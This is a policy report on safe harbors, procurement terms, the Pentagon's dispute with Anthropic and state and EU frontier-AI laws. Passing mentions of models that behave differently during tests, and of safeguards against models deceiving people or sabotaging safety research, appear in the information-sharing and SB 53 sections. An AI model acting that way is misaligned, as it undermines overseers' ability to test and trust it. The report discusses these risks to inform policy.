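In a made-up example, a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, and a safety certificate costs $3 million a year. If the certificate gave the developer a complete defence, the chance would fall to zero, saving $10 million a year on average. If it created a presumption of reasonable care, the chance might fall to 1.2%, saving $4 million. If the court could merely take it into account, the chance might fall to 1.9%, saving $500,000. The developer would buy the certificate in the first two cases but not in the third.

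The offer is also less attractive when the developer is unlikely to lose in court. If the chance of losing the lawsuit is already only 0.2%, even a complete defence saves just $1 million on average, which is less than the certificate costs.

As with voluntary commitments, the first companies to accept a safe harbor are likely to be those that already meet its conditions, because accepting adds little to their costs.

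### Liability protection in Texas and Colorado

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, includes a safe harbor for AI companies. The act bans a short list of practices, such as building AI to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully, and most of the bans apply only if the company intended the result. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from others. It is also not liable for a violation that it discovers through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

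Following NIST's guidance is therefore not a defence by itself, because the company must also have found the violation. A company that finds it by red-teaming doesn't need to follow the guidance. Rewarding companies for looking for faults is sensible, since without the defence a company that looks risks creating evidence against itself. But the clause does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds.

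The protection is worth little in most cases. The fine for a violation that the company cannot put right is between $80,000 and $200,000. A developer with a 10% yearly chance of one maximum fine expects to lose

0.10 × $200,000 = $20,000,

which would not pay for one employee to document compliance. The exposure could be much larger if a court counted many separate violations, or if one continued for months at up to $40,000 a day. However, the attorney general has to give 60 days' notice before suing. A company that repairs the fault in that time, documents the repair and changes its policies avoids the lawsuit, so it can wait for the notice instead of preparing in advance. The defence also applies only to the attorney general's cases under the act, while a frontier developer may have more to fear from injured people who sue under other laws.

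No developer is publicly known to have changed its testing because of the Texas defence.

Colorado passed a law with a similar offer earlier, but it never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It would have given developers that met its requirements a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care. It also included an affirmative defence based on curing violations and following a recognised framework. HR Dive gives NIST's framework as an example.

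Colorado's governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the new law drops both the duty of reasonable care and the affirmative defences. The firm thinks losing the defences matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer. A safe harbor is most valuable to a company that can't tell whether it is complying, and a precise rule removes much of that doubt.

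Colorado's replacement law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. Until 2030, the law gives companies 60 days to cure violations before they face civil penalties. The attorney general's office has said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this statement does not bind future enforcement. Because officials can withdraw this leniency, companies have little reason to spend money in return for it.

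Shook, Hardy & Bacon suspect that many companies adopted new procedures to prepare for the 2024 act. If so, the act's duties are a more likely cause than the defence, and most of the companies would have been AI users rather than frontier developers.

### California's SB 813

A California bill began as a safe harbor, but the legislature removed its legal protection. Under state senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

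The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts certified driving software into its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the software's developer liable. The committee's analysis also warns that certifiers competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards.

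Consumer lawyers opposed the bill. So did the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, although many of their members could have gained its protection. The Chamber objected to vague terms such as "heightened care", and both groups wanted a larger role for industry. Trade associations don't speak for every frontier developer, but their opposition suggests that many companies didn't fear lawsuits enough to want protection on these terms.

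McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, then removed the presumption in January 2026. The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire these auditors, who may take payment from the developers they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result.

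If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This clause probably adds little, because courts could already consider whether a company followed sound standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025. It resembles the weakest rule in the worked example, which saved the developer less than the certificate cost.

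California has therefore enacted a voluntary certification scheme without a safe harbor. The agency has yet to set up most of it, and there is no evidence that the scheme has changed any developer's practice. Other states are considering related ideas. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes objections from TechNet that mention a proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

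### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on 12 June 2025. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) describes it as conditional legal protection for developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. For example, if a doctor relied on a wrong dose suggested by a model, a developer that had met the conditions would be immune from a civil lawsuit over the error.

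The main conditions would require the developer to publish a model card and a specification of how it wants the model to behave. Under the *RISE Act* from the Office of Sen. Lummis, the specification includes the hidden instructions that accompany a user's request, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. Frontier developers already publish model cards, so the specification is the part that would require more of them. In *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, VentureBeat expects industry lobbyists to seek broader rights to redact.

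These disclosures could help a doctor judge when to trust a model, but the bill would not require the model to pass a safety test. The bill also has little bearing on severe risks, because a person who uses a model to build a weapon is not a professional serving a client.

The Senate referred the RISE Act to its commerce committee, and the bill is not known to have advanced since. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only one enacted law, and it was not the RISE Act. No developer is known to have published a specification to prepare for the bill, though bills can influence companies before they pass.

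### Minimum effort and tighter conditions

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's main objection, which applies to any strong safe harbor, is that a certified developer has little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certifier asks. Ordinary negligence law keeps pressure on companies to do more, because they never know exactly how much care a court will later expect. A safe harbor replaces that open-ended duty with a fixed list of conditions.

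Supporters of SB 813 replied that independent experts could update the standards as the technology changed. Lawmakers can also offer a presumption instead of immunity, make certificates expire when a model changes, or exclude reckless companies. Texas ties its internal-review defence to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so a revised profile could make the defence harder or easier to qualify for without a new law. NIST's guidance also has no pass mark that a court could easily use to measure compliance.

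Tightening the conditions answers the objection but makes the offer less attractive. Stricter conditions raise the cost c, and weaker protection shrinks the benefit (q − r) × D. A useful safe harbor has to require enough to change what a developer does and offer enough benefit to cover the cost of the change. Where expected liability is low, there may be no terms that do both. For a safe harbor to work, lawmakers may first have to make liability more likely or more expensive.

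State data-security laws are the closest precedent. Since 2018 Ohio has given businesses a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if they maintain a security programme that follows a recognised framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. Utah has a similar law, while Connecticut's protects qualifying companies only from punitive damages. No known study has shown that these laws reduced breaches.

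Many states offer companies a narrower safe harbor, excusing them from telling customers about a breach if the lost data was encrypted. Economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied American hospitals and found that encryption was not associated with fewer publicised data losses. It was associated with more losses from insider fraud and missing equipment. Their results don't isolate the effect of the legal exemption, but they show the danger of rewarding one visible measure when safety depends on several.

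### Protection for outside researchers

An outside researcher who tests a model's safeguards may have to break the developer's terms of service. The developer can then close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise both a legal and a technical safe harbor. The legal safe harbor would protect good-faith research in the public interest from lawsuits if the researcher followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. The technical safe harbor would protect the same research from account closures.

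The most important condition was that a developer should not have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then did. A company embarrassed by a discovery is a poor judge of the researcher's motives. But an honest attack on a model's biological safeguards can look identical to a criminal's, so a developer that stopped closing suspicious accounts would weaken its defences. An independent body could vouch for researchers in advance, although this would slow down those without the backing of a university or other institution.

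OpenAI reportedly responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, without making the limits entirely clear. No other frontier developer is known to have rewritten its terms because of the proposal. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in late 2026 have negotiated access, which doesn't help researchers the companies haven't chosen.

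Government has offered researchers less protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it covers searches for software flaws more clearly than tests for chatbot bias.

Researchers then sought an exemption under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, and every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions. In October 2024 it rejected one for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, including whether they produce sexually explicit or infringing material. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports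 that an official told reporters the research was outside the scope of section 1201 and the decision was not a judgment on the research itself.

Shira Perlmutter, then head of the U.S. Copyright Office, reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban on breaking digital locks. This was a weakness in the request, because a copyright exemption would not have stopped a developer from closing a researcher's account. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had supported an exemption. The next round, which has begun, will settle the exemptions that run from October 2027, according to the Copyright Office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17*.

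### Protection for sharing between rivals

American competition law makes rival developers cautious about sharing safety information, because a company that loses a private antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies share or agree to do. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards is similar. An agreement to delay the next generation of models is much riskier, because rivals would be agreeing to keep products off the market. Yet a developer may be unwilling to delay its models unless its competitors do the same.

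The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection. It shields companies from lawsuits for sharing "cyber threat indicators" with each other or the government, and exempts this sharing from antitrust law. In return, companies have to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. A method for stealing model weights would fit the definition, and a jailbreak might too, because the act covers methods of defeating a security control. The definition probably wouldn't cover a finding that a model can help a novice grow a pathogen or that it behaves differently during tests.

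Congress let the act lapse at the start of October 2025 and revived it only temporarily the following month, so companies could not rely on it for a long-term arrangement. Even while the act was in force, legal protection was not enough to keep companies sharing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated programme fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022.

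The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 without a safe harbor written for AI. The 2015 act was in force and may have reassured their lawyers, but the companies have not said so publicly. SB 813 now requires California to include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups on standards, but it gives them no exemption from competition law.

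### What developers changed

No known change in how a frontier developer tests, secures or releases its models has been attributed to a government safe harbor. OpenAI's wider protection for researchers comes closest, but academics proposed it and no government offered anything in exchange. The Forum's sharing agreement is a coincident change, because its members may not have needed the 2015 act.

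Most of the other offers cannot be placed on the scale because no developer could accept them. Colorado repealed its defences before they took effect, California removed the protection from SB 813, Congress has not passed the RISE Act, and the Copyright Office rejected the exemption for AI research. The exception is Texas, where developers can claim a defence. Claiming it based on reviews a developer already carried out would be a symbolic response, but no developer is publicly known to have done even that.

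## Procurement terms

Governments can also influence developers as customers. An agency buying AI can ask for a security certificate, a system card or the right to test the model. A developer that dislikes the terms can turn down the sale and keep its other customers. In 2026, however, the Pentagon did more than end its purchases from Anthropic after the company refused a term that would have removed two of its limits on how customers use its models.

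### How a clause reaches a developer

In the United States, a condition usually reaches a developer in four steps:

1. The president or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells agencies what to ask for.
2. A purchasing agency turns the instruction into a contract clause. For much of the civilian government this is the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use.
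3. A contractor signs. It is often a reseller, a cloud company or a software firm that has built someone else's model into its product.
4. The contractor writes the same terms into its own agreement with the model's developer. Lawyers call this a flow-down.

The last step is the weakest because a small reseller has little power to make OpenAI or Google accept new terms, yet it may have to answer to the government if they don't. GSA's first draft of its AI clause made the contractor responsible for the conduct of any company whose model it used. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the second draft also covered developers that had no contract with the government.

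### When a government has leverage

A buyer has leverage when losing the sale would cost the developer more than meeting the condition. By this measure, governments are weak customers of frontier developers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes. The figure was a ceiling over two years, or at most about $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $14 billion, so the contract was worth no more than

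$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7%

of its sales.

Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's access for $1, presumably hoping for later sales and goodwill. GSA's October 2026 deal with Anthropic gives agencies 40% off the price of using Claude and sets no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). A government that has not promised to buy anything has little business to withhold from a developer, but it may still matter as a customer the developer can cite to other buyers, or because it could regulate the developer.

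A procurement condition can also change only the version of a model that the government buys. Developers can run a model on separate servers for agencies, or switch a filter on or off for one customer. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material. Other conditions are harder to limit to the government's version. If the government required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, every customer would get a tested model.

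Government purchasing has changed a wider market before. The economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard. Private builders in those cities then adopted the standard more often, partly because local architects and suppliers had learned how to meet it. Something similar could happen in AI, but only if governments ask for something that other customers also want.

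### The White House's instructions to buyers

OMB issued two memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires them to test a system and assess its likely impact before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. It directs them to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, to avoid dependence on one supplier and to favour American AI. These duties fall on agencies, but they can't assess a model well without information from its developer.

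In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and it should not favour an ideology. Guidance issued in December by the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to get at least four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Frontier developers already published usage policies and system cards, so most of the list required little new work.

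The neutrality principle is harder to apply because people disagree about which answers are neutral. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, considers the requirement unworkable both technically and as a contract term. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

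OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test for political bias in the autumn of 2025, a few months after the order. The order may have encouraged them, but a company that sells to people of every political persuasion has its own reasons to avoid a slanted model. Neither test is evidence about severe risks.

### The GSA clause from March to October 2026

GSA published the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in March 2026. It would have required the contractor to license the AI system to the government for "any lawful Government purpose", and barred the system from refusing a request because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". GSA specified in the draft that the rule on refusals did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights.

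Suppose a government laboratory working on a vaccine asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus. The work is lawful, but the developer's classifier blocks the answer. Read literally, the draft would have required the contractor to stop the classifier from blocking it, because that needs no retraining. A refusal trained into the model could have stayed. The draft also let an agency and a contractor agree on different licence terms for a particular order, so a developer could have tried to negotiate an exception.

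The case for such a rule is reasonable. Public filters can obstruct experts who study pathogens or defend computer networks, and officials already answer to courts and legislators. But safeguards also protect against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password. A model can't verify whether a request from a government account has a lawful purpose.

Other parts of the March draft would have supported safety. The contractor would have had to provide system cards and other safety documents on request, let the government run its own tests, and report security incidents within 72 hours. It would also have had to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened the model's guardrails. Before a developer replaced a major version of a model, the contractor would have had to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days to evaluate the successor.

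The industry objected, and GSA issued a narrower draft in June. The new draft limited the government's licence to the work described in the contract and protected source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but still found some terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). Palantir, a software company that supplies the military, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

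GSA released the final wording at the end of September. It took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets the agency change its purchasing rules before completing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers decide whether to add the wording to existing contracts.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unbiased AI" | Follow the principles; named diversity, equity and inclusion as a "dogma" | Kept the principles without that example | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; supply related documents on request |
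| Companies below the contractor | Contractor answerable for all of them | Separate terms for four roles, including developer | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspending a model | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |

GSA has probably dropped the ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring's summary of the June draft doesn't mention it, and neither does the account of the final clause in Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. However, the final clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A developer therefore can't rely on its usage policy alone if an agency argues that the clause entitles it to something the policy forbids.

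The most useful term for safety in the final clause is the seven-day notice of weakened guardrails, which it keeps. The notice does not give officials a veto over the change, but they can suspend the model. A developer that might have quietly loosened a safeguard would now have to tell its customer. No developer is publicly known to have given such a notice, and the clause had been in effect for less than seven weeks by early December.

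The notice requirement may also fail to cover the companies it matters most for. Nvidia had argued that obligations should fall on whoever handles the data rather than whoever wrote the model, and the final clause largely does this. If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data and may not count as a subcontractor. The cloud company would then have to notify the government of a change that only the developer fully understands. It could ask the developer for the information, but it would need the bargaining power to get it.

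### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

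In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. It refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later appeals court opinion.

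The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies that already used them had six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

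Losing the $200 million contract would have cost Anthropic little, but losing its customers among military contractors was far more serious because those contractors include many of the largest American companies. Anthropic's finance chief told the California court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was asking for the court's help when it gave that estimate, but even a tenth of the amount would have exceeded a year of the Pentagon contract.

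### OpenAI's agreement

On the evening of 27 February, hours after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI argued that the contract still protected its limits, which resembled Anthropic's, because the contract cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company would also run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and keep cleared staff involved.

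Critics objected that the wording on surveillance was too permissive, since some large-scale collection of Americans' data is legal. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

The two companies therefore disagreed more about who could decide which uses were allowed than about which uses they opposed. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that applied even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI relied more on the law and on technical controls it would operate itself. OpenAI's approach could work as well as Anthropic's in practice if the controls are strong and the Pentagon doesn't interfere with them, but outsiders can't check either condition on a classified network.

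### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. A federal court in San Francisco heard the challenges to the wider bans and to the designation under an older military procurement law. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 because Congress had given that court alone the power to review such designations.

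Anthropic did better in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures in late March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and that Hegseth's action was "arbitrary and capricious", according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026).

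The D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law, which defines a supply chain risk more narrowly.

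The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops doing what the government needs, whatever their motive. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The judges replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military can't keep using an old version for ever.

The two courts also differed on free speech. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Lin found retaliation in the separate actions before her.

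On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was known by early December, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remains in force.

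Civilian agencies can still buy Claude. GSA announced its 40% discount about a month after the Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon argues that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the military may do, and that a private company should not add its own rules. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president in January.

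The clearest difference between Anthropic and OpenAI was that Anthropic had refused the term. A commander has good reason to want a tool that won't fail halfway through an operation, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Anthropic's model a "fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But every frontier model is a black box, and every developer changes its models' behaviour through training, so neither is a reason for the Pentagon to trust OpenAI's models and not Anthropic's.

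Part of Anthropic's argument, as Amodei wrote in February, was that frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk if used that way. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On this view, a lawful use can still be dangerous, and the developer may understand the danger better than the buyer.

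The reliability argument is strongest when the developer knows about a technical weakness. The developer's view of what surveillance is acceptable deserves less deference, because a company has no special authority over public policy, though it is still free to decide what it sells. If the Pentagon found Anthropic's limits unacceptable, it could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, which would have respected both sides' choices.

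The Pentagon's label also restricts what contractors can use in their work for the department. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the label. The ruling could also cost Anthropic business that the label does not forbid. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggests that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

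The pressure did not make Anthropic give up its two prohibitions. It may have more effect on developers that have not yet decided what limits to set and have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses. That effect would be hard to detect, because if a developer never adopts a limit, there is no policy change to observe.

### Where purchasing has raised standards

Certification is the best-established way for public buyers to ask for stronger security. A company that sells cloud services to US agencies generally needs authorisation under a federal programme called FedRAMP. A moderately sensitive service has to meet more than 300 requirements from a NIST catalogue, including rules on who can log in, how the company records activity and how it responds to a break-in. An independent assessor usually checks compliance, and FedRAMP requires continued monitoring after approval.

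Frontier developers have reached agencies partly through Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds that already had this authorisation. The requirement probably improved the systems that hold government data, because companies built separate environments and paid for assessments to win the business. It can also protect copies of model weights on those systems. But a developer's most valuable weights may sit on its own research computers, outside the assessed environment. FedRAMP also does not test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

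California has used its purchasing power to ask AI vendors for disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in 2023 to prepare rules for buying generative AI, and the state published guidelines the following year. Vendors have to disclose generative AI in what they sell and describe it in a fact sheet, while the agency assesses the risk. A vendor may notice a safety gap while describing its system, but no frontier developer is known to have changed a model's safeguards because of the rules.

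When European public bodies buy AI systems, they can choose to use model contract clauses that grew out of work by the city of Amsterdam. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published an update in March 2025. The fuller version, for high-risk systems, covers risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. A lighter version is for other systems.

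These clauses could matter more now that the EU has postponed its main deadline for high-risk systems, because a hospital could write duties similar to the law's into a contract today. But the clauses mainly concern the finished system, such as software for sorting patients, and the supplier may have little influence over the company that trained the underlying model. There is no public evidence that the clauses have changed how a frontier developer tests or secures its models.

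Public buyers' terms have focused much more on protecting their own data than on severe risks. An agency suffers directly if a supplier leaks its files, but it gains little from paying to prevent strangers from misusing the same model. GSA's March draft followed this pattern. Its testing rights covered the system set up for government users, so an agency could find a fault through testing only once it was already using the model. Agencies could set a stronger condition by buying only models that CAISI had tested before release. Such testing would benefit all of a model's users, although a developer with few government customers could still refuse it.

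### Attributed changes in both directions

Cloud security for government customers is an attributed change, since companies sought FedRAMP authorisation to sell to agencies. Authorisation mostly affects how they protect government data, and there is less evidence that it improved security in the rest of their business. Sending an agency existing system cards under the December 2025 guidance is a symbolic response. The political bias tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in autumn 2025 are coincident changes.

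Some changes loosened developers' limits on use. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers, and OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" in a contract with a department that had demanded similar wording from every supplier. Both changes can be attributed to government demand, though OpenAI says its safeguards still prevent the uses Anthropic refused. The GSA clause is too new to rate. The first useful evidence would be a case in which a developer reported a weakened guardrail to an agency and then restored it.

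## How voluntary practice becomes a legal duty

The companies that accepted the White House commitments in 2023 said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Some of those regulations now exist. Lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels have made safety frameworks, which began as company policies, a legal requirement. State attorneys general are arguing in court that a developer's assurances about safety were false. In Britain, MPs have asked ministers whether voluntary testing should become compulsory.

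### From company policy to statute

Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. In July 2025 state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, revised a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the group's advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

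New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version included a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

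At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Lawmakers added the following to that promise:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the framework current | Yearly review; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Similar to California | Regular updates, sent to the European Commission |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
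| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must follow the framework they publish and may not make misleading statements about their compliance. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, though late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

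California left out the hardest part of the Seoul promise, which was to stop if nothing could keep the risks below the company's thresholds. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but it sets no thresholds and does not require a developer to stop. AEI defends this approach by arguing that technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But under this approach, a company with a weak framework has less to comply with than a company with a strong one.

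A dispute in February 2026 showed that making a voluntary safety framework a legal duty does little to settle what the framework requires. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said this model lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

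Before 2026 this would have been an argument about a broken promise, like the one over Google's late model card, but under SB 53 it could lead to a fine. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and it is not known to have brought a case over the model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. If so, most of what the state can enforce depends on what the company writes in its plan.

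California at least has someone to check compliance, which the White House commitments never had. Cease, Weaver and colleagues report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025) that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### Signing the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detailed methods that the Act leaves out. Its safety chapter resembles an expanded safety framework. Unlike SB 53, it commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance.

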